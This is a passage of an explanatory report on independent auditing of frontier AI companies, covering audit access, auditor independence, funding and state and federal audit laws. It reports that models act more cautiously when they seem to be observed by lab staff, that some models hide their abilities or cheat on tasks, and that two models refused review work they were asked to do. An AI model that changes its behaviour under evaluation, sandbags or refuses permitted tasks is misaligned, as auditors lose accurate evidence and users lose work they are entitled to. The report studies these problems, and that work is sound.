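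Even so, the Gemini trial was a large step from the 2024 trial in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. In that earlier trial, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in and tested it on five rows of a public biology dataset. Brundage had said that AVERI's pilots would aim to go "from 0 to 1", and by that standard the Gemini trial succeeded.

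It may also become cheaper to repeat. According to the technical report, the extra computing cost is below 5% and the main expense is legal agreements and code review. Two organisations should need less of both the second time. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets.

### Testing and interviews

Once the auditor has access, it runs private tests, repeats some of the company's own, and attacks the safeguards as a determined criminal would. The company promises not to look at the auditor's questions, keep them or train on them. To check for training, auditors can plant distinctive "canary" text in the tests and see whether a future model has learned it. They must also confirm that the version they test has the same filters, tools and settings as the one in use.

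The auditor also interviews staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to people matters more than access to documents. Chiodo told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none.

A finding from August 2026 casts doubt on the tests themselves. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking, and found that the models adapted to the person. When the person seemed to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical.

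This is a problem because an auditor wants to know how the model treats other users. A model that takes the auditor for a lab employee may refuse a dangerous request that it would grant to an ordinary customer, and the auditor will overestimate its safety. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but this is no longer visible in newer models, so an auditor who reads the reasoning may find no warning sign.

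The effects were small on average, so they don't discredit every existing test, but they could still be large for particular tasks. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't know how to solve the problem. Auditors can at least vary the identity they present. Chiodo suggested sampling the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it's being observed, but Steinhardt objected that this doesn't help people anticipate new problems. Double-blind testing hides the questions from the company, but the model still has to read them and can guess who wrote them.

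### The effort behind one investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests how much work a serious audit might need. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning to examine, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each were only one million tokens long, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to finish all 1,300.

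The investigators therefore had AI do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which pay for running models on a company's servers, and OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The credits alone were worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues expected an entire AAL-1 audit to cost, and they were used to investigate seven questions about one incident. Audits that involve large numbers of agents may well exceed the proposal's estimates, although OpenAI supplied these credits free and its real cost was probably lower than the list price.

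METR called its AI analysts "often-unreliable" and warned that they might have made errors that nobody caught. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the experiments under investigation, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not have protected it if the analysts had deceived it.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI reviewers on transcripts that people had already labelled. They set the reviewers to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts. At that setting, the best reviewers caught nearly all attempts to cheat on a task and about 80% of cases in which a model hid its abilities.

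Those rates are good enough to estimate how common misbehaviour is, but not to find every serious case. Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts and 100 of them show a model hiding its abilities. The reviewer would find about 80 of these but also raise nearly 5,000 false alarms. People would have to sort through everything it flagged, and would still miss about 20 cases. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the reviewing when Hall and Thompson gave them the standard instructions.

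### Corrections and refusals

Brundage and colleagues would let a company respond to draft findings at fixed points by correcting factual errors or supplying evidence the auditor missed. The auditor would record the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final audit record. Arbitrators could settle any remaining disputes.

METR's investigation shows why such exchanges are useful. In its initial report, METR raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited the team back to clarify them. After METR noted gaps in the evidence in a further report, OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts. But OpenAI commented on emphasis and tone as well as facts, and METR made some changes in response. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected its judgement during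 editing.

Companies can also refuse access, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count an unjustified refusal against the company. For example, an auditor who is denied computing records should not accept the company's claim that it has no undisclosed models. The accounting standards they cite are somewhat milder. An accountant who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, but does not conclude that the accounts are false. The stricter rule is probably right for AI when the missing evidence concerns a severe danger, since otherwise a company could gain by hiding it. But a company may have a good reason to refuse, so Brundage and colleagues also want fair arbitration.

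### The report and its public summary

The auditor must report which risks the audit covered, what it excluded and why, including any denial of access. The auditor must also give the assurance level, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning behind each, and recommended fixes. Another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach similar conclusions.

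The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary, and the auditor would attest that it was fair. Without that attestation, a company could publish only the favourable findings.

METR already does something similar. It gave each of the four companies in its pilot a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it published, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. In the Hugging Face case, METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. Both public reports state at the start that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing else important to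 the conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR about this, but they don't have to rely on the companies alone.

### How a conclusion lapses

Each conclusion would come with the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot's safeguards work, and the company then lets the chatbot run code on users' computers. The auditor tested a system that could not do this, so the certificate would show a warning or a lower status until somebody reviewed the change. Brundage and colleagues call this live certification. They also allow a simpler version, where certificates expire on a fixed date.

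Auditors would check things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor settings that can change within hours. Information security provides a precedent, because certified organisations must maintain their controls and correct weaknesses when conditions change.

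Deciding which changes matter is much harder. Accountants can judge an error's size against a company's profits, but AI auditors have no agreed measure of how much a model must change before they need to test it again. With too low a threshold, certificates would be under review almost all the time, and with too high a threshold, they would remain in force after they had become inaccurate. The evidence in METR's pilot dates from 16 February to 16 March 2026, so readers can see how old it is. Under live certification, they would also learn when a company had changed something that undermined the result.

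### The forecasts in December 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to become possible by the middle of the year if people invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. As far as the public record shows, nobody had completed an audit described as AAL-2 or higher by early December. METR's four-company pilot came closest in its access to internal models and confidential information, but its assessment window was one month, and AAL-2 requires at least several months.

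The forecast may still have been right, because an AAL-2 audit might have been possible even though no one commissioned one. But the conditions were at best half met. The double-blind trial made progress on protecting secrets, while Krywko reported in September that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit involves.

Brundage and his coauthors thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. AAL-3 involves several years of work, so an audit at that level could at most begin in early 2027, and even that now looks unlikely. Reaching AAL-4 by late 2027 would require auditors to go, in about a year, from testing one small model on one chip to verifying everything a company does with its hardware.

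### What AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need

At the upper levels, auditors need proof that the company has withheld nothing important. One line of research, proof of training, aims to show that a particular computation produced a particular model. If auditors could account for the use of most of a company's chips this way, they could work out the largest training run it could have hidden.

Auditors also need to check secret material without seeing it, and zero-knowledge proofs might allow this. The company first publishes a "commitment", a digital fingerprint that ties it to one system without revealing that system. It can then prove a statement about the system, and anyone can check the proof without learning anything else. If the company swaps in another model, its proofs will no longer match the fingerprint. Brundage and colleagues note that the method takes too much computing for practical use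 at scale. It also can't detect a model for which the company never published a commitment, so auditors would still need to account for the chips.

For continuous monitoring, auditors could use data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. A diode could send a small, pre-agreed signal out of a data centre, for instance to show that the centre was still running an audited model, without letting anyone send commands back in. Researchers are also trying to detect changes in a model's weights from its answers alone. They have done little work on detecting changes to system prompts or filters, though companies can change these much more easily.

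The company would have to trust that the monitoring software leaks nothing, and the auditor would have to trust that nobody can fool it. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, could help with both, but it has usually taken experts years. Brundage and colleagues want research on AI systems that help write specifications and prove theorems, which could speed up the work. Anthropic described progress of this kind in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026).

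Such proofs cover only the properties someone has specified, and they can't rule out tampering with the hardware. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent teams to try to forge attestations, get around the monitoring and run hidden systems before anyone relies on the results. They also think pilots of AAL-3 could start with existing methods, such as intensive vetting of auditors, although these methods would be hard to extend to the whole industry.

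## Who pays, who oversees the auditors and who can require an audit

Better access and cryptographic proofs won't help if the auditor doesn't want to find problems. An audit firm that reports a serious problem may lose the client, and it would struggle to find another because there are so few frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues propose rules to protect auditors from this pressure and a public body to enforce them. Much of this needs legislation, and by December 2026 Illinois was the only US state that had made audits of frontier developers compulsory.

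### Independence rules

Many people who know enough to audit a frontier company have worked for one and still own shares in it. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit. Other team members would have to disclose their shares, and lead auditors would have to disclose indirect interests, such as a stake in a fund that holds the company's stock. Some former employees would have to wait before leading an audit of their old employer, because shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly.

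People moving between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could still work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor. The lead auditor might then be a front for a subcontractor who does all the work, so Brundage and his coauthors suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

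The careers of the proposal's contributors show how small the pool of experts is. Dean Ball, a coauthor whom AVERI named as an adviser in January 2026, had joined OpenAI by November, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Michael Chen, another coauthor, had gone from METR to Oxford and then to California's Office of Emergency Services. The proposed rules would not forbid either move, because they apply to auditors, but strict cooling-off periods would exclude qualified people in a field where experts move between AI companies and outside organizations this often.

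Evaluators and developers now mostly negotiate their contracts privately, and sometimes the public doesn't learn who the evaluator was, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing models before release. Brundage and colleagues want standard, published terms, so that a company can't shop around for an auditor who will accept less access.

A limit on income from one client would be the hardest rule to apply. Other professions often become concerned when a client supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor paid $1 million by one AI company would need total fees of about $6.7 million to stay within 15%, or $10 million to stay within 10%. A firm that audited only frontier companies, for equal fees, would need at least seven clients under the looser limit and ten under the stricter one. There may not be that many willing customers, and competing audit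 firms would have to share them. At higher assurance levels, where audits cost more, a $3 million contract would require $20 million to $30 million in total fees.

Brundage and colleagues therefore think AI may need a higher limit, though they don't propose a figure. Auditors could also take on other work. Large accounting firms would meet the limit easily, but they may sell consulting to the same AI companies, and the proposal calls for a strict separation between auditing and consulting. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, describes a tougher rule that limits its combined income from all for-profit AI developers to 10% of its revenue. Meeting that limit requires other income, such as donations, so a firm that depends on AI audit fees can't do it.

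### Payment by the audited company

Brundage and colleagues want an auditor's fee to be the same whatever the audit finds. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, but the auditor still has a reason to please the client. Suppose a firm charges $1 million a year and expects to keep a client for five years. If it writes a damning report in the first year, it still collects that year's fee but may lose the other $4 million. It may also lose access to the company's future models, which matters even to a non-profit that charges nothing.

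The proposal lists several other sources of money. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Regulators could run a common fund. Business customers in high-stakes sectors could pay for audits of the models they use, or an industry body could collect a levy from every developer. Even a levy of 0.2% of revenue would raise $1 million from a company earning $500 million a year, which is roughly the lower end of the proposal's estimate for an AAL-2 audit.

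None of these is a complete answer. An insurer cares about the losses it would have to cover, but losses from the worst AI disasters could exceed the limit of any policy. A levy changes where the money comes from, but an auditor still has to please the company if the company chooses it. Someone other than the company would probably also need to choose the auditor, perhaps a regulator that assigns auditors from an approved list.

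Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because they found little evidence on which works best, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry grew much further. Illinois has since passed its audit law, under which the company chooses and pays its auditor.

### AVERI's own money

AVERI is a think tank and doesn't plan to rely on audit fees, but the same questions apply to it. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to The Decoder. Brundage named the main donors, who include the philanthropic funders Coefficient Giving and Halcyon Futures, the investor Geoff Ralston and several current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. No donor supplied a majority, but that is a weak safeguard by the standard AVERI's own paper discusses, since one donor could have given almost half, more than three times the 15% limit. The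 comparison is a little harsh, because most of these donors are not companies that AVERI wants audited.

The offers of API credits are closer to the problem. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered AVERI free use of their models. Brundage disclosed the offers but not their value. Such credits can be worth a lot, as with the $400,000 of credits in METR's Hugging Face investigation. AVERI later ran its double-blind trial with Google DeepMind, one of the five companies. Testing models without credits would cost AVERI a lot, and nothing suggests that the offers changed its findings. But the AI Evaluator Forum's standard would require an auditor in the same position to disclose such offers, and readers would reasonably want to know the amounts.

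Some of AVERI's donors may also gain if auditing spreads. One is the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that works on insurance for AI and employs two of the paper's coauthors. AVERI is therefore more likely to overstate how useful audits are than to go easy on a particular developer.

### Private auditors under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly so that audits don't depend entirely on governments having enough expertise, staff and speed. They want a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB to oversee these auditors, partly because it could compete for experts by paying more than a government agency does. It would write standards, which a government would have to approve, and inspect auditors' work. One way to inspect an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access and compare the conclusions. The non-profit could fine auditors, withdraw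 their accreditation or refer serious cases to the authorities.

The overseer would also be at risk of capture. To reduce that risk, the authors would fill a significant share of its board with people from outside the AI and auditing industries, fund it from several sources, and let more than one government appoint and remove board members. Governments may be reluctant to share control of a body that supervises companies they regard as national assets. A state might create a narrower version. A bill before the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed a commission to develop standards for assessing AI systems, with seats for the attorney general, an academic, a workers' representative and the head of the state accountancy board.

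Until such a body exists, the proposal relies on the embarrassment that public reports could cause. Donors, insurers and AI companies would pay for these reports, which would appear at least quarterly and cover how many auditors there are and how good their work is. Brundage expects AVERI to do some of this reporting itself. AVERI would then be promoting audits, helping to write their standards and judging their quality, jobs that a mature system would probably separate.

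Accreditation would start with basic competence in AI, audit methods and ethics, and add specialist certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that perhaps a few hundred people worldwide work full-time at organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety. They hope to recruit academics, including graduate students who could use the income. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko in an interview that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands.

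Auditors may also need legal protection. A company whose share price falls after a bad report could sue, and a small audit firm might turn down the riskiest clients to avoid being sued. Independent researchers worry instead that a developer will suspend their accounts for testing its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours to protect people who test in good faith, follow agreed rules and responsibly disclose what they find. Developers could promise much of this protection in their contracts without waiting for a law. The protection must not be so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when someone gets hurt. Brundage and colleagues are even more wary of shielding developers from lawsuits in return for an audit, since a company might get broad immunity for a shallow audit.

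In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, took a narrower view of outside assessment than the proposal does, treating it as a supplement to companies' own work. There is a good case for strengthening that work with an internal audit team that reports to the board. Its members would work there all year, know the company well and need no special arrangement to see confidential information. They could catch many honest mistakes before an outside auditor arrived. But they would still be employees, and Brundage and colleagues consider an internal team on its own too dependent to reassure the public. An outside auditor could test the internal team's work and rely on it where it was sound, much as financial auditors do.

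### Insurance and government purchasing

Customers may want audits before any law requires them. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their general policies, while others sell special coverage for it. Exclusions often need government approval, and until a decision is made, a business may not know whether its policy covers harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly. Once coverage is clear, uninsured businesses have a reason to prefer audited models, and insurers that cover AI harm have a reason to ask for audits. Brundage and colleagues expect these incentives to work better for everyday harms from using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing it.

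Governments could also refuse to buy unaudited AI for sectors such as health and defence, and specify the assurance level and the auditor's qualifications. This is easier than regulating a whole industry, because a buyer can set its own conditions. Such conditions would not affect a developer with no interest in government contracts. Safe Superintelligence, which the authors mention, was not prioritising the release of any product, so customers and their insurers had little influence over it.

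### Evaluators inside companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. He proposed placing evaluators inside frontier companies so that outsiders could check that a slowdown was real. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

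Chiodo called the plan "extremely naive" about what such checks require, arguing that evaluators with a desk and a badge would make friends with the staff over Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." The Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the US government are an uncomfortable precedent, although Boeing paid them, whereas outside evaluators could have another employer.

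Chiodo and Edwards also distrusted the terms of publication, under which Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei ruled out removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable. That limits redaction, but a damaging finding will often rest on proprietary information. Edwards expected redaction to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one. An arbitrator with access to the full text could settle disputes over redactions, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for their own scheme.

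These objections concern Amodei's plan, but they also partly apply to AVERI's. Brundage and colleagues suggest embedded auditors as one way to monitor a company continuously at the highest assurance levels. They cite American nuclear plants and large banks, which have had resident inspectors for years. But those inspectors work for the government, so a plant or bank can't fire them. Rotating auditors regularly and having someone outside the company pay them would make the arrangement safer for AI too, though rotation would remove auditors just as they had learned how the company worked.

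In November 2026, Miranda Bogen demanded audits that can change what companies do, a challenge to auditing in general. AVERI's proposal includes recommended fixes but leaves enforcement largely to customers, insurers and regulators, so how much audits change companies' behavior will depend on the surrounding law.

### California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require an audit. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties to assess that risk, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A company could apparently comply by reporting that they were involved very little. *LawAI Research Notes II* reports that earlier versions of both bills required audits, but legislators removed the requirements.

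*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 guide to putting SB 53 into practice, supports letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Scott Singer was the lead writer, and the other writers included Chen and Conrad Stosz, who both signed the auditing paper, so the guide's support for verification is not fully independent of AVERI's case.

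The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. Brundage and colleagues report that signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on the market, unless they cannot find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. The exception for a shortage of assessors could matter a good deal while the profession is so small.

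### The Illinois law

AVERI endorsed two matching Illinois bills, HB 4705 and SB 3261, but neither became the state's audit law. Representative Daniel Didech filed HB 4705 in January 2026. A House committee took it up in March but returned it to the Rules Committee that month. The legislature's record for *HB4705* (2026) lists no vote after that. The Senate had not passed SB 3261 by mid-May, when it extended the bill's deadline again, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026).

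Legislators chose another bill, SB 315. Governing (2026) reported that it passed by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, with AI companies' support. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. From January 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly independent audit of companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, but computing power spent running the model does not. Brundage and colleagues note that computing power used this way now contributes much more to what models can do.

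The law adopts several of the proposal's ideas. The auditor must have relevant expertise and see all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted documents. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must disclose the team's conflicts of interest and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

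The audit is narrower than the one AVERI wants. It checks whether the company has followed the law's requirements and its own framework, and the auditor has no explicit duty to test a model. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor holds companies to their own standards, even if those standards are undemanding. The law's audit section sets no assurance level, no cooling-off period and no limit on income from one client. State officials and the public are entitled only to a redacted report.

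HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, could have given auditors a firmer standard than SB 315. As introduced, it would have banned companies from using or releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and required a safety plan capable of preventing such a risk. SB 315's framework rules contain neither requirement. But someone would have had to decide what was unreasonable, and opponents already thought SB 315 left too much to judgement.

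CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee that nothing in the draft would stop a next-door neighbour from serving as auditor. Legislators then added qualifications for auditors. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private firms would make highly subjective safety decisions. This is a fair criticism of any audit scheme that starts before its standards are ready, including AVERI's. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported Didech's reply that both specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work.

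An Illinois audit could still change a company's behaviour in the way Bogen wants. The auditor's recommendations are not binding, but the law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so an auditor who finds a serious breach also gives the attorney general evidence of a violation. The penalty can reach $3 million per violation, but that is only 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

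### Proposals in Congress

Federal law could replace the Illinois rules before the first audit takes place. In June 2026 a bipartisan group of representatives released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required a form of third-party audit. It would also have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) records that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

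Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then turned part of the draft into a separate bill. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed private assessors, which the bill calls IVOs, would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework and governance are adequate. This is a more demanding test than checking whether the company followed its own framework, and it is closer to what Brundage and colleagues propose.

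The advocacy group ARI objected that the bill would override state laws immediately and with no end date, while the market in private assessors would take years to set up. ARI also criticised the bill for letting developers decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweighed the risks. Illinois had already offered a gentler transition by letting a company follow federal rules instead of the state's once those rules include audits at least as strict. Neither federal proposal was law by early December 2026, and any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.
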